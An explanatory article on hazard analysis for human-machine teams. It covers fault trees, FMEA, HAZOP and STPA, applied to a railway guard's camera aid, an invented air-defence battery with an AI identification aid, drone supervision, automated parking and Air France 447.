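# Hazard analysis for human-machine teams: deriving safety requirements when AI information can mislead people

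## What hazard analysis is and where people fit in it

Hazard analysis is the part of safety engineering that identifies how a system could cause harm before it does, and uses those findings to set requirements for the people who build and run it. It took shape in American aerospace in the 1950s. According to Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), the US Air Force lost 7,715 aircraft between 1952 and 1966 and blamed most of the accidents on the pilots. A few engineers argued that safety had to be designed in, like performance or structural strength, but the Air Force took little notice until it began to develop liquid-fuelled ballistic missiles. These often blew up, and the Air Force could not blame pilots because the missiles had none.

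How to account for the person in a system is still a difficult question, and it gets harder when that person makes decisions with a computer's help. A human-machine team is one or more people and one or more machines that share a task and depend on each other's work. A decision aid is a system that gives information or recommendations to a person, who then makes the decision. Both terms apply whether the machine is simple or sophisticated. For example, a parking sensor and a neural network that marks suspicious patches on an X-ray are both decision aids.

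### From a loss to a requirement

Hazard analysis starts with people agreeing on which losses to prevent. A loss is an outcome that people with a stake in the system find unacceptable, such as a death, an injury, pollution or a failed mission. Leveson reports that the losses for a probe to an icy moon included missing scientific data and contamination of the moon with organisms from Earth.

A hazard is a state of the system that leads to a loss under unfavourable conditions. A cloud of toxic gas escaping from a chemical plant is a hazard. Whether anybody dies depends on the wind and on who lives nearby, and the plant's designers control neither. SEBoK's *System Safety*, an entry in an online guide to systems engineering, quotes a looser definition from a US military standard, which counts any real or potential condition that could lead to a mishap. Leveson objects to such wording because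 it makes every aircraft in flight a hazard, which designers can't prevent. In her sense, two aircraft closer together than the minimum separation are a hazard, because the system never needs to be in that state. Her definition also leaves out the word "failure", since some failures create no hazard and a hazard can arise even when every part works.

Training material from the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission defines risk as the probability of an incident together with its consequences. A safety requirement is a testable statement of what a part of the system, a person or an organisation must or must not do to prevent a hazard.

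Leveson's example is the automatic door of a train. Each hazard, turned round, gives a requirement:

| Hazard | Requirement |
|---|---|
| The train starts with a door open | The train cannot move while any door is open |
| A door opens while the train is moving | Doors stay shut while the train moves |
| A door opens away from the platform | Doors open only when the train has stopped at the platform, except in an emergency |
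| A door closes on someone | The doorway is clear before the door starts to close |
| A door stays shut on an obstruction, or never closes again | A blocked door reopens, then closes by itself |
| Passengers cannot escape between stations | Someone can open the doors anywhere once the train has stopped |

The requirement to open only at a platform conflicts with the requirement to let people out between stations. Finding such a conflict on paper is much cheaper than in a finished train. The hazards also depend on the surroundings. In an office building, a sensible requirement for the same door is that it opens whenever anyone requests it.

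Analysts also have to decide where the system ends. If they include only the door controller, the guard who presses the "close" button is part of the environment, and the guard's mistakes are outside the designers' control. Including the guard in the system lets the designers address those mistakes.

### Three established methods

In fault tree analysis the analyst picks one undesired event, the top event, and works backwards to its causes one step at a time. For example, the top event might be "the door closes on a passenger and stays closed". With a passenger in the doorway, this happens if the door gets a command to close and the sensor that should reopen it fails, so an AND gate joins those two causes. The command can come from a short circuit or from a guard who did not see the passenger, so an OR gate joins those. The events at the bottom of the tree are its basic events, and the smallest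 combinations of them that produce the top event are the minimal cut sets. Here those are "short circuit and failed sensor" and "guard's oversight and failed sensor". If the basic events are independent, the analyst can approximate the probability of the top event by multiplying the probabilities within each cut set and adding the results. A person enters the tree as a basic event with a probability. Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues (2002), in *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications*, a guide for NASA, give the example of a technician who leaves equipment misaligned after a test. They add that analysts generally do not model errors of commission, which are wrong actions taken rather than right actions omitted, because the list of possible wrong actions is endless and their probabilities are hard to assess. This is a serious gap for decision aids, because a doctor who gives the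 wrong drug on a screen's recommendation has made an error of commission.

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) works in the opposite direction. The analyst lists the ways each component can fail and works out how each failure affects the whole system. Stamatelatos and colleagues give the example of two amplifiers in parallel, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing. In 90% of failures the amplifier goes "open", which does no harm because the other one keeps working. Another 5% are short circuits, which bring down the system, and the last 5% cover 28 rarer modes that the analyst cautiously counts as equally bad. The chance of a harmful failure is then 2 in 10,000, compared with 2 in 1,000 if every failure counted. The method considers one fault at a time and does not cover combinations. It treats a person as another component, with failure modes such as "does not press the button". Leveson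 criticises this approach. She writes that engineers usually treat human failure as a departure from a prescribed sequence of actions, just as they would treat the failure of a part. Yet studies of operators, even in nuclear plants, repeatedly find that people modify their written instructions, for reasons that seem quite rational given their workload and time limits.

HAZOP, short for hazard and operability study, is the standard method in the chemical and process industries. A team divides the design into sections and applies guide words such as "more", "less" and "late" to what should happen in each. For "more flow" in a pipe, the team works out what could cause it, what would follow and which safeguards exist. Other versions apply guide words to information or human tasks, so a deviation can be something a person does, such as omitting a step or giving a command too early. Stefanakos,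 Bradley and colleagues (2026) used one of these versions in *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* to analyse a two-armed robot that holds patients with weak upper bodies in position for breast X-rays. They combined the guide words omission, commission, early, late and value with STPA, a newer method that treats accidents as failures of control. Many of the hazards they found came from bad timing, premature actions and people misreading the robot's state, without any part failing.

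### A wrong decision with nothing broken

Suppose the railway gives its guards a decision aid. Cameras film the doorways, software checks the images for obstructions, and a screen next to the button shows each door as clear or blocked. The specification requires the software to detect anything wider than ten centimetres, and the software meets this requirement. A child's hand in a doorway is narrower than that, so the software misses it and the screen shows "clear". An experienced guard follows the procedure and presses the button, and the door closes on the hand.

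An FMEA of the software would list no failure here, since the software did what its specification required. A fault tree would include the guard's failure to notice the blocked door as a basic event, quite possibly with a probability estimated before the cameras were installed. HAZOP is the most likely to find the problem, because the guide word "value" leads to "screen shows clear when the door is blocked". But the team still has to judge whether the guard would notice, and may be tempted to list "guard also looks along the platform" as a safeguard.

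Leveson argues that in most accidents involving software, the software met its requirements, but those requirements specified unsafe behaviour or omitted something that safety needed. She cites a study by Lutz of 387 software errors that testers uncovered on the Voyager and Galileo spacecraft. The safety-related errors came mostly from gaps between the written requirements and what the system needed, and from misunderstandings about how the software connected to the rest of the system. This evidence is limited to two spacecraft that flew long before today's AI, but machine learning probably makes the problem worse. In the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a committee of US experts found that most work on writing requirements assumes decision aids that behave the same way at every use, whereas learned systems can perform poorly on data only slightly different from their training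 data. The committee also describes an AI for detecting diabetic eye disease that matched specialists under controlled conditions but proved unusable in clinics in Thailand. The case is evidence of a tool that did not fit its setting, not of repeated wrong diagnoses, but it does show that testing an aid alone reveals little about how the team will perform.

*Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981) distinguishes good decisions from correct ones. A decision is good if it turned out well, and correct if it was right given the information available at the time. Someone who buys shares that then fall 20 points has made a bad decision, but it may still have been correct. The guard's decision was bad but correct. It was also an induced error, meaning a bad decision that the person would not have made without the machine's faulty information.

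So when a team gets something wrong, the analyst has to find out what happened to the information. Three things could have happened, and each requires a different fix.

*The person misreads correct information.* The screen correctly marks door 4 as blocked, but the guard reads it as door 5. A clearer layout or training would help, as would a lock that keeps a blocked door from closing whatever the guard presses.

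*The person acts on faulty information.* This happens in the example of the child's hand. Retraining the guard achieves little, because the guard did what the training taught. The requirement has to change what the software detects, change what it displays when a detection is uncertain, or give the guard a second view that does not depend on the same cameras.

*The information never arrives.* The camera at door 6 has lost power, and the screen shows only blocked doors, so door 6 looks clear. Missing information is also a kind of faulty information, but it deserves separate treatment because nothing on the screen prompts the guard to check. Leveson gives a real example from Three Mile Island, the American reactor that had a serious accident in 1979, where the instruments did not provide what the operators needed to recover. The obvious requirement is that the aid must show when it has no view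 of a door.

The borders between these categories are not always clear. A screen may be accurate but so cluttered that even a competent guard could not read it in the two seconds available. It seems fairer, and more useful for redesign, to call that faulty information rather than misreading.

Automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output without enough checking or to miss what the machine fails to report, makes all this worse. In an invented example, the software misses one obstruction in 1,000, and a guard looking without any aid misses one in 100. A fault tree's AND gate that treats the two as independent gives one missed obstruction in 100,000. If the guard has come to rely on the screen and overlooks half of the obstructions the software misses, the figure becomes one in 2,000, which is fifty times worse. Experiments would have to measure the real size of the effect, but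 engineers already know the danger of wrongly assuming independence from their work with hardware. Stamatelatos and colleagues show that three redundant parts, each failing once in 1,000 times, all fail together once in a billion times if they are independent, but about once in 100,000 if 1% of failures have a cause that all three share.

People who adapt are also difficult to model with fault trees. Stamatelatos and colleagues tell analysts to cut feedback loops out of the tree so that no system appears as a cause of its own failure. That may be a fair simplification for a pump and its controller. But when a guard has stopped looking because the screen was right all year, cutting the loop leaves out the behavior most worth studying.

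### The dispute over "human error"

NOPSEMA's *Human factors*, guidance from Australia's offshore energy regulator, gives the common definition of human error as a failure of a planned action to achieve a desired outcome. By that definition, the guard who misread the screen and the guard whom the screen misled both made a human error. Critics of the term see this as a problem because "human error" names a result but sounds like an explanation.

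Leveson doubts the common claim that pilots cause 70 to 80 percent of aircraft accidents. She argues that the less investigators know about an accident, the more likely they are to blame the operator, and that thorough investigations almost always find other factors. Her example is the 1995 crash of a Boeing 757 near Cali, Colombia. The official report listed four causes, all shortcomings of the crew, including their failure to go back to basic radio navigation once the flight computer became confusing. The computer had removed the intermediate waypoints from the display when the crew selected a direct route, and it used different names from the printed charts, but the report listed these only as contributory factors. Such judgements rely heavily on hindsight, because the investigator knows which detail mattered and the crew did not. Leveson wants investigators to ask why the action made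 sense to the person at the time.

The category of human error is still useful before anyone has explained why an error happens, because it helps to find the tasks that need redesign. Regulators use it in roughly this way. NOPSEMA treats error as an outcome of the organisation, the job and the individual together. Britain's safety regulator, HSE, expects companies with major accident risks to analyse their safety-critical tasks, in more depth where mistakes would have more severe consequences. Human reliability analysis, a family of methods that estimate the probability of human error in a task, likewise begins by identifying where errors are likely.

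An example Leveson uses to argue against blaming workers also supports the reply. Between 1888 and 1894, 16,000 American railroad workers died coupling railway cars and 170,000 were crippled. Managers blamed carelessness and said the only remedy was to tell the men to be more careful. Congress required automatic couplers in 1893, and by 1896 the death rate had fallen by 35 percent. The managers' explanation was worthless, but counting deaths by task had identified the right task, and nobody needed a theory of attention to see that workers should not have to step between two cars about to meet.

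The objection therefore seems right about accident reports but much weaker against the term's use in design. An analyst who writes "guard error" next to a task has only identified where to look for a cause. The analyst still needs to establish whether the guard misread the screen, believed incorrect information on it, or had no information there to read.

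## Describing the team and listing its unsafe decisions

The railway guard's team was easy to describe because it had one person, one screen and one button. Most teams have more people and more commands, and an analyst who just looks for possible mistakes will find only the ones that come to mind. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) gives the search a fixed order. In their handbook for the method, Leveson and Thomas (2018) divide it into four steps. The analyst first states the losses and hazards, then draws how the parts of the system control one another, and then lists the commands that would be dangerous and the circumstances that make them so. These three steps don't require a theory of why people make mistakes. In the fourth step, the analyst explains how each dangerous command could come about, which for a person includes what they believed at the time.

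### An invented air-defence battery

This example and its numbers are invented. A battery of surface-to-air missiles defends a port. Airliners use a route nearby, and friendly military aircraft fly from an airfield behind the port. A radar follows every aircraft within range and keeps a running record of each one, which operators call a track. A machine-learning decision aid labels each track hostile, friendly or unknown and shows a confidence beside the label, as in "hostile, 87%". An officer watches the screen and either authorises an engagement, which lets the battery fire at that track, or withholds authorisation.

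The aid cannot fire a weapon, but it can still contribute to a death. In *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams*, van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues (2023) point out that a system that sorts contacts into friendly and hostile may well lead people further down the chain to use force. They use this example to argue that the ethical questions about military AI extend well beyond autonomous weapons.

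Step one starts by listing the losses. *Introduction to STPA* (Thomas, 2020) gives a sample list for military systems: death or injury among non-hostile forces, mission failure, loss of sensitive information, and loss of or unintended damage to equipment. Because an air route is so close, the battery's list has to cover civilians as well as forces.

- L-1: People who are not hostile die or suffer injury.
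- L-2: An attack kills people in the port or damages it.

The hazards come next, each with the losses it can lead to.

- H-1: The battery's fire endangers an aircraft that is not hostile. [L-1]
- H-2: A hostile aircraft gets close enough to attack the port. [L-2]
- H-3: The battery has too few missiles left for the attack it faces. [L-2]

"The aid marks an airliner as hostile" is deliberately left off the list. Leveson and Thomas say hazards should describe the state of the whole system, never a single component, because naming a component this early makes it easy to overlook other causes. An analyst who began with the aid's error might never consider an officer who misreads a correct mark. Leveson and Thomas also advise listing no more than about seven to ten hazards and leaving the word "unsafe" out of them, since the list is supposed to define what unsafe means.

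*A Systems Approach for Eliciting Mission-Centric Security Requirements* (Carter, Bakirtzis and colleagues, 2017) defines hazards differently. In its armed drone example, the unacceptable loss is friendly casualties, the hazard is friendly forces inside the targeting area, and the constraint is that nobody may give the command to fire while they are there. This works for a strike whose planners can keep troops out of the area, but it would not work at the port, where friendly aircraft and airliners are within missile range all day. Their presence is therefore not a hazard by Leveson's definition.

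Measures that reduce H-1 can also worsen H-2, and vice versa. For example, a battery that never fires avoids H-1 completely but does nothing to prevent H-2. *A Socio-Technical Feedback Loop for Responsible Military AI Life-Cycles*, by Heijnen, Schoonderwoerd and colleagues, describes a similar trade-off at a base where a guard can order rapid-fire guns to stop vehicles packed with explosives. The guard may mistake an innocent vehicle for an attacker, or an attacker for ordinary traffic. Any change to the aid or the procedures therefore has to be checked against both hazards.

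### Drawing who controls whom

In step two, the analyst draws a control structure, a model of the system made of feedback loops. In each loop, a controller gives commands, called control actions, to the process below it and receives feedback about the result. The controller chooses its commands using a process model, which is whatever it treats as true about the situation. A person's process model is their mental model.

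The Mars Polar Lander, which Leveson and Thomas mention, shows why the process model matters. Its software was meant to shut down the descent engines as soon as sensitive sensors in the legs registered a landing. Engineers knew that unfolding the legs also produced a signal, but the software requirements left this out. All the parts worked, but the software's process model was wrong. The software treated the signal as a touchdown and shut down the engines while the craft was still 40 metres up.

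Vertical position in the drawing shows authority, so commands go down and feedback goes up. An arrow means only that a channel exists, so the analyst does not assume that anyone obeys the command or that the feedback is accurate.

In the drawing for the battery, air-defence command is at the top. It gives the officer the rules of engagement and a list of closed airspace, and receives reports in return. The officer is one level down and can send two commands to a fire-control computer: "authorise engagement", with a track number, and "cancel". The computer chooses a launcher, fires and guides the missile, and reports its status. An authorisation stays open until the officer cancels it, so that the battery can fire again after a miss. The missiles and the aircraft are at the bottom. Information about the aircraft travels up through the radar to the aid, which passes it to the officer as marks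 and confidences. The officer can also call an aircraft by radio and telephone civil air traffic control. The telephone line is drawn sideways because neither end has authority over the other.

To find missing feedback, the handbook has the analyst work out what information the controller needs for each responsibility and where it could come from. A computer that has to pulse an aircraft's brakes during a skid must detect the skid, so it needs the wheel speeds. The officer, who has to cancel an engagement if the target turns out to be friendly, must know that a missile is in the air and that the aid has changed its mark. If the screen refreshes a mark only when the officer selects the track again, the analyst can see the missing feedback on the drawing before anyone has discussed human error.

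### Instrument or second decision-maker

It is not obvious whether the drawing should show the AI aid as a source of feedback to the officer, like a radar or a thermometer, or as a controller that itself proposes actions.

Leveson and Thomas reserve the word "control" for purposeful decisions made to achieve a goal, usually with authority over whatever receives the command. Causing a reaction is not enough, since a pilot who declares an emergency makes air traffic control respond but has no authority over it. By this definition, the aid provides feedback, not control. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (2025) treats a comparable case differently. In that case, a machine recommends a landing order for aircraft, and the human may accept it or follow their own plan. The paper's table of failures records the recommendation as a "decide"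 step by the machine, which the human then observes.

Modelling the aid as feedback hides the choices built into it. In step three the analyst examines only commands, so nobody lists the ways a mark could appear too early or stay on the screen too long. Leveson and Thomas think that treating a command as feedback usually matters little, because the analyst will find the same scenarios in step four when looking at missing or delayed feedback. That seems right for a missing or late mark, but it is less convincing for an aid that ranks tracks or turns a probability into a label. The handbook's prompts about feedback mostly concern sensors that fail, lag, lose power or measure the wrong thing. Somebody also had to decide whether the aid marks a track hostile at 60% or at 90%, and that threshold trades H-1 against H-2. The threshold can be wrong even when every sensor works, and an analyst who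 thinks of the aid as a sensor may not look for that error.

Modelling the aid as a controller gives "propose engagement" a full analysis of its own, but it can also make the officer look like the part that carries out the proposal. The handbook's checklist makes this worse because it lists an unsafe input from another controller as one cause of an unsafe command, with a note that the analysis of that other controller already covers it. An analyst could therefore trace the officer's wrong authorisation to the aid's wrong proposal and stop there, missing cases where the officer misreads a correct mark, or doubts a wrong one but has no other source to check it against.

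It is probably safest to give the aid both roles. Its marks are feedback, and anything it does without waiting for the officer is a control action, such as reordering the list of tracks, removing one from the screen or sounding an alarm. A practical test is to work out what happens if the officer does nothing. In the battery's normal mode nothing happens, because only the officer can start an engagement. Suppose the battery also has a mode for mass attacks, in which it fires at every track marked hostile unless the officer objects within ten seconds. In that mode the aid controls the launchers, and the officer's command is "veto". The two modes need separate drawings because the officer's silence is harmless under H-1 in normal mode but can lead to an airliner being shot down in mass-attack mode.

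*Defining Collaborative Control Interactions Using Systems Theory* (Kopeikin, Leveson and Neogi, 2023) compares today's human-machine systems with human teams. In today's systems, the human typically sets a goal, supervises the automation and intervenes. Members of human teams also establish roles among themselves and change who has authority over what. If engineers build machines that work this way, as Kopeikin and colleagues want to, one fixed hierarchy will no longer describe the team.

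### The table of unsafe authorisations

An unsafe control action is a command that leads to a hazard in a particular context and under the worst conditions. Each entry has five parts: who gives the command, the way it is unsafe, the command itself, the context, and the hazards. For example, the officer (who) gives (way) "authorise engagement" (command) when the track is an airliner (context), which leads to H-1 (hazard).

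The analyst checks each command in the control structure under four headings. The command may be dangerous when the controller does not give it, when the controller gives it, when it comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or when it lasts too long or ends too soon. The following table covers "authorise engagement" in the battery's normal mode.

| Heading | Unsafe control action | Hazards |
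|---|---|---|
| Not given | U-1: The officer does not authorise engagement when a hostile aircraft is closing on the port | H-2 |
| Given | U-2 (wrong target): The officer authorises engagement of a track when the aircraft is civilian or friendly | H-1, H-2, H-3 |
| Given | U-3: The officer authorises engagement of a hostile aircraft when an airliner is close to the missile's path | H-1 |
| Given | U-4: The officer authorises engagement of a distant hostile aircraft when a nearer one requires the last missiles | H-2, H-3 |
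| Wrong time or order | U-5: The officer authorises engagement of an unidentified aircraft before it has had time to answer a radio call | H-1 |
| Wrong time or order | U-6: The officer authorises engagement when the missile can no longer reach the hostile aircraft before it attacks | H-2 |
| Wrong time or order | U-7: The officer authorises engagement in a sector before friendly aircraft have left it | H-1 |
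| Wrong duration | U-8: The officer leaves the authorisation open after the hostile aircraft has turned away and entered the air route | H-1, H-3 |
| Wrong duration | U-9: The officer cancels the authorisation after a miss, when the hostile aircraft is still closing on the port | H-2 |

U-2 covers at least three scenarios. The aid may mark an airliner hostile and the officer may believe it. The officer may correctly decide on track 4127 but then select track 4172. Or the radar software may reassign the track's number to a different aircraft just before the officer presses the button. All three belong in one row because Leveson and Thomas require the context to be the true state of affairs, whatever the controller believes. Wording the row as "authorises engagement when wrongly believing that the aircraft is hostile" would exclude the second and third scenarios before anyone had thought of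 them. In those two scenarios the real attacker also keeps coming, so the row lists H-2.

The analyst keeps a row in the table even if a safeguard exists, because the safeguard might not work and the analyst assumes the worst case. U-2 would therefore stay even if the fire-control computer might refuse to fire into the air route. The handbook treats people and machines alike in this respect. For example, a flight crew can command a computer that controls the brakes to switch off. Failing to give this command is unsafe when the brakes behave abnormally, and giving it is unsafe when the brakes work normally and the aircraft needs their anti-skid function.

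The entries on timing and duration deserve particular attention when one member of the team is a computer. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), which applies the method to people losing control of AI systems, suggests that unsafe decisions of these kinds could be especially hard to prevent because humans and AI can work at very different speeds. At the battery, the aid can revise a mark several times while the officer is still on the telephone.

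Leveson and Thomas describe the four headings as provably complete, meaning that there is no fifth kind of unsafe command. Even if they are right, the list of contexts may be incomplete because it depends on what the analysts know. Analysts who have never heard of an airliner with a broken transponder are unlikely to consider one. Harrington (2025), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of Sociotechnical Systems*, adds that engineers often believe that being human enables them to spot flaws in how people and systems fit together, but experience has not supported this belief. The officers who will use the aid should therefore help to write the table.

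Each unsafe decision in the table can be rewritten as a constraint. For U-2, the constraint is that the officer must not authorise engagement of a civilian or friendly aircraft. This alone does not help an officer looking at a track marked "hostile, 87%". A constraint on a person becomes useful only once the designers have decided what the rest of the system must provide so that the person can meet it.

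### An operator who approves plans for several drones

*Hazard Analysis for Human Supervisory Control of Multiple Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (Johnson, Kopeikin and colleagues, 2021) applies these steps to a team whose software does propose actions. One operator supervises several drones. The operator sets the mission's goals and limits, software called the fleet controller works out a plan, and the operator approves or denies it. This arrangement is appealing because, according to earlier research cited in the paper, one person could directly control only four or five vehicles but could supervise around twelve. The fleet controller has both of the roles described above. It commands the drones and sends its proposals up to the operator as feedback.

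The losses were a failed mission, death or permanent disabling injury, and loss of or damage to the drones or equipment. The hazards included drones that do not complete their tasks, drones that suffer structural damage, and drones that fly too close together or too far apart. For the command "approve", their table has three unsafe entries:

- The operator does not approve a plan that meets the flight or mission objectives.
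- The operator approves a plan that does not meet them.
- The operator approves a plan too late, when it will no longer meet them.

They marked the duration heading as not applicable because an approval is a single, momentary command. The battery's officer gives an authorisation that stays open, so the same heading produced two rows there. Whether a heading applies depends on how engineers have built the command, so it is worth rechecking whenever the design changes.

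Their entries are also much broader than the battery's. "Does not meet the flight or mission objectives" would include a plan that sends the drones to the wrong target, but a reviewer could not tell from the wording whether anybody had considered that. Broad entries are reasonable in an early, abstract model, but for a system that can kill people, sending drones to the wrong target should have its own row.

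Johnson and colleagues then give three scenarios for the late approval. In one, a plan is not urgent when the fleet controller sends it but becomes urgent as the mission changes, and nothing alerts the operator. In another, the fleet controller revises the plan so often that the operator can never finish assessing one version before the next arrives. In the third, a plan goes out of date between approval and execution. This could happen because the design lets operators approve plans far in advance, because interference delays the command, or because nobody can modify a plan after approving it. All three scenarios can happen to a careful operator, and more training would do little to prevent them.

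The full analysis produced 130 scenarios, 65 design recommendations and 64 questions for the designers. One recommendation is that the system must alert the operator when a task becomes urgent. One question is which controller must ensure that a command is still appropriate if time passes between approval and execution. The totals show that an abstract model is enough to generate many specific scenarios, recommendations and questions. They are weaker evidence that the analysis found the important scenarios, since the paper does not compare its scenarios with operating experience or another method's results.

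### When the person is in charge only on paper

The operator who receives a new plan before finishing with the last one still has an "approve" button and full authority, but in practice controls very little. Boardman and McNeish, in *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, call this problem "nominal human control". The system includes a person mainly to satisfy a policy or to take the blame, and that person has little or no influence on what happens.

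Boardman and McNeish, of Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, build on six dimensions of human control that a NATO research team developed. Each dimension is a matter of degree and can change during an operation. Boardman and McNeish also recommend that projects treat the loss of appropriate human involvement as a risk to manage, and STPA is one way to do this.

The difficulty is where to put it. If the officer has too little time, the likely result is that the battery fires at an airliner or fails to stop an attacker. Lack of time is then a cause of H-1 or H-2 and belongs in step four. But Boardman and McNeish also report a distinction between effective human control, which serves performance, and meaningful human control, which serves legal and ethical duties. Someone who cares about the second kind will object to a battery that fires without an informed human decision even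 if the aircraft was hostile and the port was saved. If the people with a stake in the system take that view, they need another loss:

- L-3: The battery uses lethal force without an informed human decision.

The matching hazard, H-4, is that the battery can fire at a track the officer has no real control over. The handbook allows analysts to split a broad hazard into parts, and they can use the six dimensions to split this one.

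| Dimension of human control | Hazard: the battery can fire while... |
|---|---|
| Freedom of choice | the officer's console offers no option except the engagement that the aid ranks first |
| Ability to change what the system does | the officer cannot cancel an engagement or limit where the battery fires |
| Time to decide | the officer has less time than it takes to check the track |
| Understanding of the situation | the officer has no accurate picture of the other aircraft near the track |
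| Understanding of the system | the officer cannot tell what a "hostile" mark is based on, or how old the data are |
| Ability to predict | the officer cannot foresee how the aid will behave when an enemy jams the radar |

Boardman and McNeish offer sample requirements for each dimension, but these contain vague terms such as "sufficient time", which every project has to define for itself. Time is the easiest to turn into a number. Suppose the radar picks up an attacker 40 kilometres from the port, flying at 250 metres per second, and the attacker can release its weapons at 10 kilometres. The attacker covers the 30 kilometres in between in 120 seconds. The aid needs 20 of those seconds to settle on a mark, the battery needs 10 to launch, and the missile flies for 30, which leaves 60 seconds for the officer.

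One minute may be enough to check one track, but if four attackers appear together, the officer has only 15 seconds for each. If trials show that a proper check takes 25 seconds, the officer has time for two tracks, and a third creates the hazard even though the officer, the aid and the button have not changed. A designer can test for this. The other dimensions are harder to measure, especially the two about understanding, for which trials have to find out what officers actually know about the aid while they are using it.

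More time is not always available. Van Diggelen and colleagues distinguish real-time control, exercised when the problem arises, from prior control, exercised beforehand. Prior control allows longer thought but relies on older and less accurate information about the situation, so the researchers usually favour combining the two. According to GovConExec's *NATO Report Examines Meaningful Human Control in Military AI Systems*, the research group behind a later NATO report concluded in January 2026 that meaningful human control should be seen as part of a whole system of people and technology. The report described 17 possible approaches, including technical design and training.

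At the port, air-defence command could decide in the morning to ban the battery from firing into the air route. The officer would then have fewer tracks to judge during an attack. But air traffic control may move the route at noon, and the no-fire area would then no longer cover it. "Set no-fire area" is therefore also a control action, and the analyst has to check it under the same four headings.

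## Explaining why a person would take an unsafe decision

The battery's table lists nine unsafe control actions but does not explain why a trained officer would take any of them. Analysts look for explanations in the fourth step of STPA, when they write loss scenarios, which describe how an unsafe control action could occur or how the system could fail to carry out a safe one. Suppose the officer cancels an engagement and a faulty data link loses the command. The officer decided correctly, so the analyst can look for the cause in the equipment. It is harder to explain why an officer would give the wrong command.

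Leveson and Thomas build such scenarios backwards from the unsafe action. The analyst works out what the controller would have to believe for the action to make sense, then what information could have produced that belief, and finally how that information could have arisen when the truth was different. In their example, an aircraft lands and its braking computer does not brake. This would happen if the computer's process model still showed the aircraft in flight, which would happen if no touchdown signal arrived. The signal could be missing because the wheels are skimming over a wet runway and turning too slowly to register a landing. An analyst who stopped at "no touchdown signal" would probably ask for a more reliable sensor, even though no sensor failed in this scenario.

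The same chain partly explains why people make unsafe decisions. Leveson and Thomas list four ways a controller can end up with a wrong process model: the information is wrong, it arrives late or never, the design doesn't provide it, or the controller receives correct information but misinterprets or ignores it. Engineers can trace the first three through the equipment. For the fourth, they can read a computer's code to see why it misinterpreted a signal, but they can't inspect an officer's reasoning that way. A scenario that ends with "the officer ignores the warning" therefore explains little more than "guard error" did.

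### What the person believed, and why

France's 2017 MIT thesis, *Engineering for humans*, identifies the same gap. STPA made analysts consider how conditions in the system lead to errors, but gave them little guidance on why people behave as they do. Earlier work at MIT had tried to provide that guidance. Stringfellow's *Accident Analysis and Hazard Analysis for Human and Organizational Factors* (2010) introduced guide words that direct the analyst to the context in which people and organisations make decisions. Thornberry's *Extending the human controller methodology in Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis* (2014) added two categories of cause, one for failures to detect or correctly interpret feedback and one for designs that invite an inappropriate action. In France's view, such efforts had not produced a method that was both widely accepted and easy to use.

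*Engineering for Humans* (France and Thomas, 2017), a conference paper with the same main title as the thesis, extends STPA to explain why unsafe behaviour may seem appropriate at the time. The analyst examines how the person chose the action, what they believed, and how they came to believe it. These beliefs can be about the state of the process (for example, which mode a machine is in), its behaviour (what it will do next, or in response to a command) or the environment.

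In *STPA Applied to Automotive Automated Parking Assist* (2016), a team from General Motors and MIT, including Green, Vernacchia, France and Thomas, shows how this works for a car that parks itself. Their unsafe control action is that the driver does not brake when the computer parking the car does not react to an obstacle. The table lists the analyst's questions, with an answer for each part.

| Part of the decision | Questions for the analyst | A possible answer |
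|---|---|---|
| Choice of action | Does the driver know that this command is available? What else could the driver do? What other goals does the driver have? | The driver sees the danger but tries to switch the parking system off instead of braking |
| Belief about state | Could the machine have changed mode by itself or ignored an earlier command? Which phase of the task is it in? | The driver thinks the system is on when it is off |
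| Belief about behaviour | What does the driver think each command does? How does the machine behave in other modes? What has the driver seen it do before? | The driver thinks the system will brake by itself |
| Belief about the environment | What has changed nearby? Which similar places has the driver been in? Does the driver realise what they do not know? | The driver sees the obstacle but not that the car is heading for it |
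| How the belief formed | Did the feedback arrive? Did the driver notice and understand it? What did training and experience teach? | The system switched itself off, and the driver did not notice or did not understand the change |

Separating the choice from the beliefs is useful because a person can understand the situation correctly and still act unsafely. Green and colleagues describe a driver who knows that the system is on, that it has not reacted yet and that there is an obstacle in the way. This driver might not know that the brake pedal works while the car is parking itself, might decide to turn the system off, or might still be waiting for the computer to act. A brighter obstacle warning would not help in the first two cases and might not help in the third.

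Analysts can also easily overlook whether drivers realise what they do not know. A driver who believes there is no pedestrian behind the car has no reason to look, but one who is unsure may check. A designer who can't make a display more accurate may therefore still be able to prevent an accident by showing people the limits of its information.

Green and colleagues counted the unsafe control actions for four versions of the system, each taking over more of the driver's work than the one before. The last column, calculated from their counts of shared entries, shows how many of the driver's unsafe actions were absent from the version above.

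| What the system does | Computer's unsafe actions | Driver's unsafe actions | Driver's new ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steers | 5 | 42 | – |
| Steers and brakes | 13 | 41 | 6 |
| Also changes gear and accelerates | 28 | 38 | 8 |
| Also watches for obstacles | 28 | 44 | 12 |

Automating more of the task did not reduce the number of ways the driver could go wrong. Each version removed some and added others, and the most automated version had the most. These counts depend on how finely the analysts divided the table entries, and they do not measure how often drivers would make each mistake. Still, they suggest that engineers should not expect the human part of an analysis to shrink as the machine takes over more of the work.

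### The pilots of Air France 447

France and Thomas demonstrated their extension on how pilots control pitch, the angle of an aircraft's nose, when recovering from a stall. They used scenarios from Air France Flight 447, an Airbus A330 that crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing everyone on board. Ice had blocked the tubes that measure airspeed, and the autopilot disconnected. According to Human Factors 101's *Air France Flight 447*, the pilots' own inputs took the aircraft outside its safe limits within a minute. The angle of attack, the angle between the wings and the oncoming air, rose above 40 degrees. At such an angle the wings stall, meaning they lose much of their lift, and the pilot has to lower the nose to recover. The engines worked normally, and a recorded voice repeatedly called out "STALL".

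The unsafe control action here is that the pilot commands nose-up when the aircraft has stalled. An analyst can apply the extension's questions to the published facts of the accident.

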